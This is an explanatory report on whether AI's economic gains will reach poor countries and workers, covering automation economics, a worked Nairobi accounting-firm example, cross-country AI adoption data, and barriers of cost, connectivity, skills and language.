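# Will AI's Economic Gains Reach Low-Income Countries and Workers?

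## What is a gain from AI, and how could it reach a poor country or worker?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to need human thought, such as spotting disease in a scan, forecasting rain, drafting a letter or writing computer code. Economists class it with steam power, electricity and the internet as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy, keeps improving and leads to inventions that build on it. Earlier general-purpose technologies made the world far richer but also widened the gap between rich and poor countries. The size of AI's gains therefore doesn't determine who will receive them.

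The World Bank classifies countries by national income per person as low, lower-middle, upper-middle or high income. "Developing countries" here means all but the high-income group. About 6.8 billion people live in them, according to the Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, which calls AI a historic opportunity for these countries. The Bank is urging them to adopt AI quickly and adapt it to local needs, so its optimism needs checking against independent research.

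### The four places a gain can go

A productivity gain means that the same people and equipment produce more, or produce the same amount with less work. The benefit can go to workers as wages, to owners as profit, to customers as lower prices or better service, or to the government as tax. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) similarly covers AI's effects on workers, producers, consumers and governments in turn.

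Better service is easy to overlook as a gain because it may have no price. According to the World Bank, sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 physicians per 10,000 people in 2019, against a world average of 16.7. If software lets a nurse in a free clinic read a scan that no doctor would have seen, the patient benefits without paying.

Competition, bargaining power and ownership mostly determine how the savings from AI are split among customers, workers and owners. Sellers who compete hard have to pass their savings on to customers. Workers who could easily move to another employer can ask for part of the savings as pay, while those who could not will probably get little. Ownership determines who receives the profits and in which country they are spent.

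### An accounting firm in Nairobi

Suppose a small accounting firm in Nairobi has an owner and one employee. All the figures here are invented to show the mechanism. The employee earns $5 an hour and prepares monthly books for 40 clients, who each pay $30. Each client's books take four hours, for a total of 160 hours a month. The firm then subscribes to a foreign AI tool for $50 a month, which cuts the time per client to two hours and frees 80 hours that had cost $400 in wages. Suppose the firm fills those hours with other work that brings in $400, all of which is a gain, and that the Kenyan tax office takes a fifth of any extra wages and profit but nothing from the subscription.

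| Who receives the $400 a month | Many competing firms | One dominant firm |
|---|---|---|
| Employee, after tax | $40 | $8 |
| Owner, after tax | $16 | $256 |
| Clients, through lower fees | $280 | $20 |
| Foreign AI provider | $50 | $50 |
| Kenyan tax office | $14 | $66 |

With many firms in the market, rivals buy the same tool and undercut one another. The fee drops from $30 to $23, which saves the clients $280 in total. Other firms also want accountants who can use the tool, so the employee gets a raise of $50 before tax. The owner keeps an extra $20 before tax, perhaps for adopting the tool a little earlier than rivals did.

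Now let the firm dominate its market. Clients have nowhere else to go, and it trims the fee by 50 cents. The employee has few other places to work and gets $10 before tax. The owner's profit rises by $320. The software and the hours saved are identical in the two columns. The tax office actually does better under the dominant firm, because it can tax a profit and cannot tax a fee that nobody charged. (Clients who save on bookkeeping may earn more themselves and pay tax on that, if they are registered to pay at all.)

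The company with market power may also be abroad. If a single company supplied the tool and no accountant could stay in business without it, that company might charge $250 instead of $50, and only $150 of the gain would stay in Nairobi. Training an AI model is expensive and serving one more user is cheap, as Zeytoon-Nejad points out, and this favours very large suppliers. Even so, the price of a given level of ability has fallen. The World Bank reports that the cost of processing a million tokens (fragments of words) with a model about as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell from roughly $20 in late 2022 to $0.07 in late 2024. The newest models cost more, but an accountant who can make do with last year's ability has some protection. That protection is greater if the model is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published its internal values and anyone with suitable hardware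 can run it.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about the 80 freed hours. If nobody in Nairobi wants more accounting, the owner may cut the employee to half time. The $400 is then the employee's lost pay, which has moved to other rows of the table. The firm's saving becomes a gain for the country only if the freed hours go into something useful, which is far from certain where many people are already short of work.

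### What happens to workers when software takes over a task

The standard tool for thinking about this comes from two economists. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe production as a range of tasks. A shirt needs design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales, and for each task a firm uses either labour or capital, a term that covers machines and software alike. Automation means that capital takes over a task from a person. It has two effects on the demand for labour:

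- The displacement effect: people lose the task, so a smaller share of what the industry earns goes to workers.
- The productivity effect: the task becomes cheaper, output grows, and firms want more labour for the tasks that people still do.

Third, new technology helps workers by creating tasks in which people have the advantage, such as repairing the machines or designing software. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect.

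By definition, the total wage bill equals output (strictly, value added) multiplied by the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers. In the model, tasks lie along a line of length one from N − 1 to N, ordered so that people's advantage over capital rises towards N. Capital does the tasks up to a point I, and people do the rest. In the simplest version, where each task takes a fixed share of spending, the labour share is N − I.

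If N is 1, I is 0.4 and output is 100, workers receive 60. If automation then raises I to 0.5, the labour share falls from 60 to 50 percent. Workers as a group are worse off if output rises only to 110, because they receive 55, and better off if it rises to 130, because they receive 65. They break even at 120. If new tasks also raise N to 1.1, the labour share returns to 60 percent, and the wage bill is 66 even at an output of 110. Automation on its own always lowers labour's share, but the wage bill can rise or fall, whether automation comes alone or with new tasks. How a change in the wage bill divides between pay and the number of jobs depends on the labour market.

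Mediocre technologies, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so technologies", harm workers most. Their example is automated customer service, which displaced staff without working much better than they did. Highly productive automation also displaces workers, but it produces large savings that create demand for labour elsewhere.

The saving depends on the wage, so it is smaller in poor countries. The 80 hours cost $400 in Nairobi but would cost $4,000 in a city where accountants earn $50 an hour, and the subscription is $50 in both places. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that where wages are low and workers plentiful, automation brings modest productivity benefits and could reduce the demand for labour. Low wages give employers less reason to automate, which slows any such fall in demand, but they also mean that workers get less back when employers do automate.

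The World Bank bases its hopes on a different case, in which AI does work that nobody was doing. Primary schools in low-income countries have about 40 pupils per teacher, against about 15 in high-income countries, and the shortage of doctors is worse. A tool that fills such a gap does not displace any workers. This argument is strong for medical screening or advice to farmers, but much weaker for call centres and bookkeeping, where the software would do tasks that low-paid workers already do.

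Both outcomes have happened before. Between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread, the labour share in American farming fell from 33 to 17 percent. Demand for labour in the whole economy still rose, because activity moved into industry, which used more labour. The labour share in industry rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890. A country without a growing sector that needs many workers could not count on the same result.

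For recent decades Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the effects from American industry data:

| Effect on US labour demand, percent a year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Productivity | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Growth of the wage bill per person | 2.5 | 1.33 |

For forty years, new tasks almost exactly offset automation, but then they stopped doing so. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated both effects indirectly, from changes in each industry's labour share that wages and capital costs could not explain. They assumed that only one of the two effects occurs in an industry in any five-year period. They also left out the income of the self-employed, which is acceptable for the United States but would be a serious omission in most poor countries.

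### How researchers score a job's exposure to AI

Much of the evidence on AI and jobs is about exposure, which is the share of a job's tasks that AI could perform or assist with, whether or not anyone uses it. Exposure includes both automation, in which AI does the task, and augmentation, in which AI helps a person do it.

Researchers generally build the scores from official lists of occupations and the tasks in each. Human raters or a language model score each task by how much of it AI could do, and the occupation's score is the average across its tasks. For the Nairobi employee, entering receipts would score high, visiting a client to find the missing ones would score low, and the whole job would score somewhere in between. Researchers then count the people in each occupation to get a figure for a country. The World Bank treats high exposure as a sign that AI is more likely to automate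 the job, and medium exposure as a sign that it is more likely to complement the worker.

The share of jobs counted as exposed to AI depends heavily on the threshold the researcher chooses. The Bank's threshold counts about a quarter of all occupations as exposed. Other studies count every occupation above the median score, so they report much larger shares of employment. When the Bank applied the median to its own scores, its results were close to theirs. Two reports can therefore give very different numbers for "jobs exposed to AI" even if they score every job the same.

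Exposure scores also cover only today's tasks, so in the task model they capture a possible rise in I but miss any rise in N. The World Bank acknowledges that its figures may therefore understate AI's potential to complement workers. The scores also don't indicate whether the bookkeeper has a computer.

### Work in poorer countries

The firm in Nairobi is unusual in having an employee and registered accounts. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90 percent of people work in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves, according to International Labour Organization data cited by the World Bank. Most of these businesses are in farming, retail and hospitality. Most of the work is manual, and much of it is informal, meaning it takes place outside registered firms and formal contracts.

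This changes how a gain can arrive. A woman who sells vegetables from her own stall has no employer who could bargain with her or replace her with software, and her profit is her wage. If AI helps her waste less stock, she keeps the saving until neighbouring stalls do the same. After that, most of it goes to her customers through lower prices, and many of them are also poor. She can also gain as a customer, from cheaper goods or a better clinic. Tax is the least promising route, since a government collects little from businesses it has no record of. So for a large part of the world's poor, policies and forecasts that consider only wages and jobs miss most of what could happen, good or bad.

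### How long earlier technologies took to arrive

The World Bank says high-income countries began using the steam engine about 80 years before lower-income countries adopted it widely. It puts the delay at about 40 years for electricity and about 20 for computers and the internet. These numbers are rough. Brookings' *Whoever leads in artificial intelligence in 2030 will rule the world* (2020), a commentary that the Bank cites, gives the same three numbers for a different period, the time from a technology's invention to its widespread use.

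Both draw on *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017), which covers 25 technologies in 139 countries. It finds that countries adopted steam and motor ships an average of 110 years after their invention, electricity after 47 years, personal computers after 14 and the internet after 6. Whichever figures one uses, the wait has become much shorter. AI has continued the trend, with middle-income countries supplying half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch.

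Earlier access to new technologies has not brought non-Western countries equal benefits. Comin and Mestieri separate the date a technology reaches a country from the intensity with which the country then uses it. AI reached Nairobi when someone there first used it, but its intensity depends on how many firms, clinics and farms use it, and for how much of their work. Over two centuries, the gap in arrival dates between Western and other countries narrowed, while the gap in intensity grew. Non-Western countries used the average technology about 47 percent as intensively as Western countries did, and this ratio was about 40 percent lower for technologies invented a century later.

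Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri used their estimates in a growth model, differences in how countries adopted and used technology accounted for about three-quarters of the widening. When they kept intensity of use at its pre-industrial level, the model's income ratio in 2000 was almost the same as in 1820. These results depend on the model and on the assumption that 25 technologies represent all the others, though the widening gap in intensity of use held under a range of alternative specifications.

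Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why use diverged. Brookings suggests one reason is that general-purpose technologies build on each other. A country can skip landline telephones and go straight to mobiles, but it cannot run computers without electricity. Another reason is that firms have to reorganize to benefit from a new technology. The World Bank notes that factories that bought electric motors had to rearrange their floors before the motors made much difference, and that businesses that bought computers spent years changing how they worked before productivity rose.

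## Who uses AI, and how wide is the gap between countries and firms?

According to Microsoft, about 29 percent of working-age people in the Global North and about 16 percent in the Global South used generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request, in the second quarter of 2026. Over the previous year, this gap widened in percentage points but barely changed as a ratio. The Southern average includes both fast-growing Asian economies and the poorest countries, where the limited evidence suggests very low use.

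### Richer and poorer regions

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) measures adoption as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product during the period. Microsoft released second-quarter figures on 21 September 2026, and the regional averages for that quarter appear in a news story that the Thai site RYT9 published a week later. The ratio in the last column is the Northern average divided by the Southern one.

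| Period | Global North, % | Global South, % | Gap, points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9 | 13.1 | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8 | 16.2 | 12.6 | 1.78 |

From the first row to the last, use grew by 26 percent in the North and 24 percent in the South. Because the North started higher, it gained more points at nearly the same growth rate, so the gap in points widened even though the ratio between the two barely changed.

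Microsoft wrote in May that adoption was growing more than twice as fast in the North as in the South. That is true in percentage points, since adoption rose by 2.8 points in the North and 1.3 in the South in early 2026. Relative to each region's starting level, however, it grew 11 percent in the North and 9 percent in the South. In the following quarter the South grew slightly faster, by about 5.2 percent against 4.7, but rounding could explain the difference. The South is not catching up, but these figures are weak evidence that it keeps falling further behind. The gap in percentage points still matters because it more closely reflects how many people go without AI.

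Microsoft's world average for AI use in the second quarter was 18.8 percent, which implies that roughly two-thirds of users already live in the South, along with about four-fifths of working-age people.

Income explains only some of the differences between countries. The United Arab Emirates had the highest share of working-age people using AI in the second quarter of 2026, at 73.3 percent, followed by Singapore at 64.3 percent. The United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based, came 21st with 33.0 percent, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese technology news story. Thailand's share was only 13.4 percent, but it had grown by 36 percent between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. Over the same period, the share grew by 31 percent in Laos and by 25 percent in both Vietnam and Cambodia, compared with 20 percent in the Global North.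 Twelve of the fifteen economies where AI use grew fastest were in Asia, and none was in Africa.

Microsoft bases its estimates on telemetry, the usage data that its software sends back, and adjusts them for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. The estimates probably depend more on these adjustments in countries where most people go online by phone, using software that Microsoft does not make. When families share a device, several users can look like one. The table's "Global North" and "Global South" categories do not match the World Bank's income groups, so it does not show low-income countries separately.

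A different method partly supports Microsoft's figures. In *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, Mollins, Descubes, Aranda and colleagues (2026) counted visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites and removed people who appeared at more than one. In the countries of the Global Partnership on AI, mostly richer economies, average use rose from about 18 percent of the population in January 2025 to 28 percent a year later. Singapore reached 63 percent, almost exactly Microsoft's figure for early 2026.

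The two methods give less consistent estimates of growth. Mollins and colleagues found that use more than doubled in Japan and Türkiye during 2025, while Microsoft's estimates rose by about a third in both countries over a similar period. Mollins and colleagues acknowledge that web traffic is hard to estimate for small countries and misses AI built into other software, which is the way many businesses use AI.

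### The four income groups

The best starting point for low-income countries is an older World Bank estimate of ChatGPT use in April 2025. About 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT. The share was 5.8 percent in the upper-middle-income group and 4.7 percent in the lower-middle-income group, but only 0.7 percent in the low-income group. Internet users in high-income countries were therefore about four times as likely to use it as those in upper-middle-income countries, and about 36 times as likely as those in low-income countries. These shares exclude people who are offline, so the gap would be wider across whole populations.

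These ratios are far larger than Microsoft's 1.8 to one, and the contrast is sharper when both sources are compared among internet users. Microsoft puts internet access at about 90 percent in the North and 66 percent in the South, so the North's lead among people online in early 2026 was only about 1.3 to one. Some of the disagreement comes from what each source counts. The World Bank's figures cover only ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in China. China was by far the largest upper-middle-income country in 2025, and its people mostly use Chinese chatbots, so 5.8 percent is a poor measure of AI use in much of that group. The Bank's estimate is also more than a year old and relies on web traffic, which has the problems already described. The size of the gap for middle-income countries is probably best treated as unsettled. The evidence that low-income countries are far behind is stronger,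 because China's absence cannot explain their 0.7 percent.

Middle-income countries can have low rates of use and still account for half of ChatGPT's early traffic, because total traffic depends on the number of people in a country as well as how likely each of them is to use the product. Suppose, in round numbers, that high-income countries have one billion internet users and 25 percent of them use a chatbot, or 250 million people. If middle-income countries have four billion internet users and only 5 percent use one, or 200 million people, they supply 44 percent of the users across the two groups, even though each of their internet users is only a fifth as likely to use a chatbot. Their share of visits would reach half if their chatbot users were somewhat more active than those in high-income countries.

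The traffic figure also covers the first half of 2023, while the rates are for April 2025. Low-income countries contributed very little of the traffic in any case. They made less than 1 percent of visits to generative AI websites in March 2024, according to an estimate cited in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026).

India is a real example of a high total with a low rate. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the chatbot Claude, publishes an Economic Index on how people use it. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic listed India among the five countries with the most Claude use, alongside the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea. To compare countries of different sizes, the company also calculates a usage index:

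usage index = a country's share of Claude use ÷ its share of the working-age population

Anthropic's index of Claude use gives a country a score of 1 if it uses Claude as much as its working-age population would predict. In September 2025, Anthropic reported scores of 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Singapore therefore used Claude 23 times as much per working-age person as Nigeria. The index measures the amount of use, not the number of users, so a few heavy users can raise a country's score.

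Anthropic found that, across countries, 1 percent higher income per person was associated with a 0.7 percent higher usage index. If that relationship held at all income levels, a country with ten times another's income per person would use Claude about five times as much per person (10^0.7 ≈ 5.0).

Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalysed the company's data and argued that income does not predict AI use among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. When Strauss split the countries into three equal groups by income, the relationship between income and use weakened in every group and largely disappeared in the middle one. Some weakening is expected because countries within a group differ less in income, so other influences matter more. Still, the objection is a good reason not to predict a middle-income country's AI use from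 its income alone. Better policy or a language that AI supports well could plausibly raise use substantially.

Anthropic's researchers reported "no evidence that low use countries are catching up" and none that high-use countries were pulling away, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide*. Despite that headline, the finding describes a steady gap, much like Microsoft's ratio. Claude is one company's product and, like ChatGPT, is not available in China, so Anthropic's data are useful for checking the other sources but can't replace them.

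### Which firms use AI

A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as a user in all of these figures. Business use of AI matters more for productivity. In 2026 the World Bank surveyed more than 4,200 firms of at least five workers in the United States and six developing countries.

| Share of firms using | United States, % | Average of six developing countries, % | Gap, points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
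| Chatbots | 34 | 20 | 14 | 1.7 |
| Agents and process automation | 24 | 10 | 14 | 2.4 |

Agents are AI systems that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. A firm can try a chatbot with just a phone and a free account, but an agent that sends out invoices needs the firm's orders and prices in digital form, permission to use its systems and someone to catch mistakes. Developing countries trail by the same number of points on chatbots and agents, but in relative terms they are further behind on agents. This resembles the gap in intensity of use that Comin and Mestieri found for older technologies.

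The American lead was also wider among larger firms, even though large companies in developing countries can usually pay for software and often deal with foreign customers. So the gap does not come only from developing countries having more small businesses. Developing countries also have fewer of the office jobs that AI could assist with, but the World Bank finds that this explains only part of their lag. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions among the other constraints.

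Within countries, the firms that adopt AI tend to be those that were already doing well. The World Bank found that a firm's management and other capabilities, record of innovation, access to markets (through exporting, for example) and productivity all predict whether it uses AI and how sophisticated that use is. Earlier investment in other digital tools also helps, because a firm that already keeps its accounts on a computer has less to change than one that keeps them in a notebook.

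These correlations don't show that AI made the firms productive. Good managers may adopt AI early and also run their firms better in other ways. But if AI does raise productivity, the early gains in a poor country will go mostly to its stronger firms, and will reach other people only if those firms hire, raise wages or cut prices.

The survey excludes businesses with fewer than five workers, such as the two-person accounting firm in Nairobi. That is a serious omission in countries where most people work in very small businesses. The smallest businesses are less likely to have the management, exports and digital records that are associated with adoption, so 20 percent is probably too high for all businesses in the six countries. The survey may also miss some AI use, since a manager might not know that an employee drafts emails with a chatbot on her own phone. Its yes-or-no measure also doesn't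 distinguish a firm that uses AI once a week from one that runs its customer service on it.

In this survey, chatbot use among businesses in developing countries is well below the American level, at 20 percent compared with 34 percent. Yet the title of one World Bank chart implies that these businesses have caught up with American ones in using AI. That may be true on another measure, because estimates of business adoption vary greatly with what counts as AI and which firms are asked. Elsewhere in the same report, the Bank says that developing countries still lag, which fits the survey better.

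### What people use AI for

Businesses that use AI mostly use it for general office work. The World Bank lists summarizing information, writing, analysing data, translating, dealing with customers and developing software. What individuals use AI for varies more with their country's income.

Daepp and Slaughter studied conversations with Bing Copilot, a free Microsoft chatbot, from April to September 2024. They sampled up to 250 users per country and up to 20 conversations per user, for a total of 686,722 conversations from 54,841 people in 227 countries and territories. A language model summarized what each person's conversations had in common, then used that summary to classify each conversation by purpose. The summary helps because a question about the French Revolution could be homework or curiosity, and the person's other questions may show which. On a test set, the model's labels matched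 those of one of two human reviewers 73.8 percent of the time, while the two reviewers' labels matched each other 69.8 percent of the time.

The table shows the correlation between countries' rank by income and their rank by how common each purpose was. It runs from −1, where the purpose was always more common in poorer countries, to +1, where it was always more common in richer ones.

| Purpose | Rank correlation with income per person |
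|---|---|
| Schooling | −0.64 |
| Paid work and job search | −0.38 |
| Personal care, including health | +0.52 |
| Leisure | +0.69 |
| Household tasks | +0.76 |

People in poorer countries used the chatbot more for school and, to a lesser extent, for work, while people in richer countries used it more for leisure. Use for household tasks and personal care also rose with income, but together these were the main purpose for fewer than 10 percent of users. Research on the early internet found roughly the opposite pattern, with more advantaged people spending more of their time on email and news and less advantaged people spending more of theirs on entertainment.

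This is moderately good news for poorer countries, because schooling and work can raise later income, while leisure usually cannot. The benefit for students depends on whether they learn from the chatbot or just have it do their assignments, and data on the purpose of conversations don't show which. The figures are also shares of each country's conversations, so where hardly anyone uses AI, even a large share about school means few students.

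Anthropic's data, from a different chatbot and a later period, show a similar pattern. Work is the most common use of Claude overall, but use for coursework is highest in the countries with the lowest income per person, and personal use is highest in rich countries. Anthropic suggests that this is because poorer countries are at an earlier stage of adoption, when users are more likely to be students or technical people. If so, the mix in those countries may shift towards personal use as adoption spreads.

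The Copilot results are especially open to that explanation. Daepp and Slaughter excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations in order to study regular users, so their sample covers the most active users of one product in 2024, who were probably an unusual group in low-income countries. Their correlations also give a small island nearly the same weight as India, so they describe the typical country better than the typical person.

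In Asian and African countries, English was much more common in the conversations than among the population, and the languages that AI models handled badly were especially rare. Some people who used English may be better educated and more comfortable in it, while others may speak a local language at home and switch because the answers are better. People who know no English are likely to get less from AI.

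Daepp and Slaughter cite earlier Microsoft research on countries where most people speak a language with little text online. AI adoption there was about 20 percent lower than demographics, income and internet access would predict. This barrier can fall quickly for some languages. Microsoft links South Korea's recent surge in adoption to the release of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was substantially better in Korean than its predecessors. But Korean has far more online text for models to train on than most African languages.

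All of these sources count people who use AI directly, and almost all of them measure chatbot use. Governments in lower-income countries rely overwhelmingly on predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies instead of writing. According to the World Bank, they use it mostly for decision support, for analysing maps and satellite images, and for early warning of hazards. A farmer without a smartphone may get a flood warning from such a system by text message and not appear in any count of AI users. Adoption figures therefore miss some of the ways poor people could benefit from AI, although it is not yet widespread in government in countries of any income level.

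## Is it compute, data, power or skills that poorer countries lack?

Poorer countries are short of all four, but each shortage holds back different people. Most people in low-income countries have no internet connection. Those who do have one face expensive phones and data, weak digital skills and AI that works badly in their languages. Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, is scarcer still. This shortage hardly affects people who only want to use a chatbot, because it can run in a data centre abroad, but it matters much more to those who want to build or adapt AI in their own country.

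### How large a gap needs explaining

The World Bank points out that the gap in ChatGPT use between internet users in high- and low-income countries is 36 to one, while the gap in their jobs' exposure to AI is about three to one. If use depended only on the jobs people do, the two gaps would match, so differences in jobs leave a factor of about 12 unexplained.

About 93 percent of people in high-income countries used the internet in 2024, against roughly a quarter in low-income countries, a ratio of 3.7 to one. Across whole populations, the gap in ChatGPT use therefore breaks down roughly like this:

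3.7 (internet access) × 3 (exposure) × 12 (everything else) ≈ 130

The factor of 12 is uncertain. The Bank counted users by internet address, so a person with a phone and a laptop may be counted twice, probably more often in rich countries. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, add that exposure scores can rely on American job descriptions. A clerk in a poorer country probably does fewer tasks that AI could help with, so the real difference in exposure may be larger than a factor of three. Correcting either problem would reduce the factor of 12. But people who are online in a low-income country are probably more urban and better educated than their neighbours, and such people tend to hold more exposed jobs, in which case exposure would explain less of the gap. The errors would have to be very large to remove a factor of 12, so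 something besides a lack of internet access and office jobs is holding people back.

### Compute can come from abroad

High-income countries had 77 percent of the world's data centre capacity in June 2025, middle-income countries had 23 percent and low-income countries had less than 0.1 percent, according to Mahler and colleagues. Per person, the United States had 200 times as many servers as middle-income countries and 20,000 times as many as low-income ones. Chip-making is even more concentrated. American companies design most of the chips that train AI, a Taiwanese company leads in making them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips.

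People in middle-income countries use AI far more than their local hardware would suggest. Internet users in high-income countries were only about five times as likely to use ChatGPT as those in middle-income countries, a much smaller gap than the one in servers. Mahler and colleagues explain that this is possible because computing power is highly tradable. A farmer in Brazil can send a photo of a diseased plant to a data centre in another country and get an answer, and a developer can rent a data-centre server by the hour.

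Whether a country needs its own hardware depends partly on the size of the model. A model's parameters are the numbers that store what it has learned, and the computer running it has to hold them in memory. The World Bank gives these rounded figures, which work out at up to two gigabytes per billion parameters:

| Parameters | Memory needed | Where the model can run | Connection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
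| Up to 10 billion | 2–20 GB | Phone or laptop | None |
| 10–100 billion | 20–200 GB | Single server | Local network only |
| More than 100 billion | More than 200 GB | Data centre | Constant internet |

A clinic with no reliable connection needs a model small enough to run on its own laptop. A ministry may want a mid-sized model on its own server so that health or tax records stay in the country. Renting is cheaper for light users, but heavy users save money by owning the hardware because they avoid a fee for each request. In larger middle-income countries, a nearby data centre can make AI tools respond faster.

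Some firms in poorer countries have trouble renting compute because they struggle to obtain foreign currency or cannot use a credit card to buy tokens from a foreign provider. The Bank says the most advanced firms can often work around this, but smaller ones cannot. A start-up may therefore be unable to rent available compute because it cannot pay in dollars.

### The phone and the data cost more than the AI

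For an ordinary user in a low-income country, the largest expense is usually getting online.

| Item | Cost in low-income countries |
|---|---|
| Typical smartphone | About 60% of a month's income (about 4% in high-income countries) |
| Fixed broadband, 5 GB | 29% of average monthly income |
| Mobile data, 5 GB | More than 15% of the average person's total budget |

The first two figures come from the World Bank and the third from Mahler and colleagues, who note that households in these countries spend about 60 percent of their budget on food. The mobile data alone would take nearly half of the rest.

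The AI itself can be very cheap by comparison. For a hypothetical person with $50 a month to spend, mobile data would cost at least $7.50. At the late-2024 price of $0.07 per million tokens, $7.50 would buy more than 100 million tokens from a model about as good as the first ChatGPT. Developers pay that price, and newer models cost more, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also offer some free access to their chatbots. A fixed subscription to the imaginary $50 accounting tool from Nairobi, however, would use up this person's whole budget, however little she used it.

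Building more mobile masts would extend coverage to only a small share of the people who lack mobile internet. According to the World Bank, 3.4 billion people lack it, but 3.1 billion of them already live within range of a mobile broadband signal. Cost is one of the main reasons they stay offline. The Bank credits Kenya's removal of a 16 percent tax on handsets with raising purchases by more than 200 percent. Removing the tax could lower the price by only about 14 percent, so other changes probably contributed to the rise. Still, cheaper handsets are a plausible way to bring more people online.

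Many people in low-income countries lack even a basic phone or the electricity to charge one. Only 63 percent of adults there own any mobile phone, and fewer own a smartphone, while 95 percent of adults in upper-middle- and high-income countries own a mobile phone. Less than half the population of low-income countries had electricity in 2023. Even a grid connection doesn't guarantee power, since about three-quarters of firms in sub-Saharan Africa report outages.

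Poorer countries lack electricity partly for financial reasons. Many developing countries require their state-owned power companies to sell to rural households below the market price, and governments often pay the difference late. The companies then lose money on every extra unit they sell to these customers, so they limit connections and hours of supply. Building more power stations would not solve this problem on its own.

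### Many people online lack basic digital skills

Fewer than 5 percent of people in low-income countries used basic digital services such as email, web search and online payments in 2023, according to International Telecommunication Union figures cited by Mahler and colleagues. If about a quarter of the population is online, at most one internet user in five had these skills. This fraction is rough because the two figures come from different years and may define use differently, but it suggests that weak skills account for a good part of the unexplained factor of 12. Someone who uses the internet only to message relatives may not know that chatbots exist or what to ask one.

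Poor literacy is a more basic barrier. The World Bank reports that 89 percent of ten-year-olds in sub-Saharan Africa cannot read and understand a simple text. Voice tools can let people use AI without reading, and these tools may improve faster than schools do. They do less to help people judge the answers they get. A farmer, for example, still has to know her soil and weather well enough to notice when the advice does not suit her field.

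### Why models work worse in some languages

A language model learns from text, so it tends to do best in languages with a lot of text online. English accounted for about 43 percent of web addresses in a large public collection of web pages in February 2026. The number of speakers matters much less. Finnish and Catalan count as well-documented because people have digitized a lot of text in them, while Hausa, which 94 million people speak in Nigeria, does not.

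The World Bank cites a test of language models in 16 African languages, covering general knowledge, mathematics and language understanding. On average, the models' accuracy was about 45 percentage points lower than in English and French. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and the Bank notes that newer ones do increasingly well even in the 13 official languages of Mali. So the gap is probably smaller now, perhaps much smaller for languages with some text online.

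Models that perform well in a standard language may still perform poorly in the dialects people speak. In a 2026 study of Arabic that the Bank cites, replacing one key word in a formal sentence with its Egyptian equivalent cut one leading model's accuracy from 94 to about 65 percent and another's from 90 to about 55 percent. Published scores for Arabic would therefore be a poor guide to how well a model works for someone who types in Egyptian dialect.

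Some languages also cost more to process. Providers charge by the token, a small piece of text, and a model that learned mainly from languages in the Latin alphabet tends to split other scripts into many more tokens for the same content. If a question in Amharic, which has its own script, took three times as many tokens as its English translation, a developer would pay three times as much to process it. Splitting text into such small pieces can also lose meaning, so the user may get a worse answer.

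Translation doesn't solve every problem with data, because models also reflect the diseases, laws and customs of the places their data come from. A tool trained on British hospital records to pick out likely COVID-19 patients did much worse on records from Viet Nam, where the patients were different.

### Why firms say they do not use AI

The World Bank surveyed firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, and Thailand about their main reason for not using AI. Lack of knowledge and high cost were the most common answers, ahead of privacy worries, a shortage of skilled workers, a lack of data, and regulation.

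These answers come from firms that already have the basics. More than three-quarters use messaging apps, social media and standard office software. None of the six countries is classified as low-income, and the reported reasons don't include electricity or internet access. The survey therefore can't show whether power matters less than knowledge in a place like rural Mali.

Lack of knowledge seems to be a real obstacle for firms like those in the survey. In a study of start-ups in middle- and high-income countries, telling some of them about other firms' successful uses of AI raised adoption by 44 percent. Firms can also start with very little. In Nigeria, 21 percent of firms that keep their records mostly by hand use AI in some form, usually a chatbot on a phone.

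Some firms do without AI because workers cost less, not because they lack compute, data, power or skills. Machines that cut and sew clothes have existed for decades, but factories in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Viet Nam seldom use them. Shops with cameras in place of cashiers are rare in poor countries for the same reason. Better electricity or training would not change this, and low adoption of such tools is not a sign of failure.

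### What small AI can get around

The World Bank uses the term "small AI" for AI tools that suit places with weak power, devices and connections. These tools may use a small model, do one narrow job, or reach people through a basic phone. Mahler and colleagues also recommend small AI, because a phone can identify a crop disease from a photo while using hardly any mobile data.

Technical progress has made this approach much more practical. In 2022, the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters, but by 2024 a model with 3.8 billion could match it. Based on the memory figures above, a model that capable could then run on a phone instead of needing a data centre.

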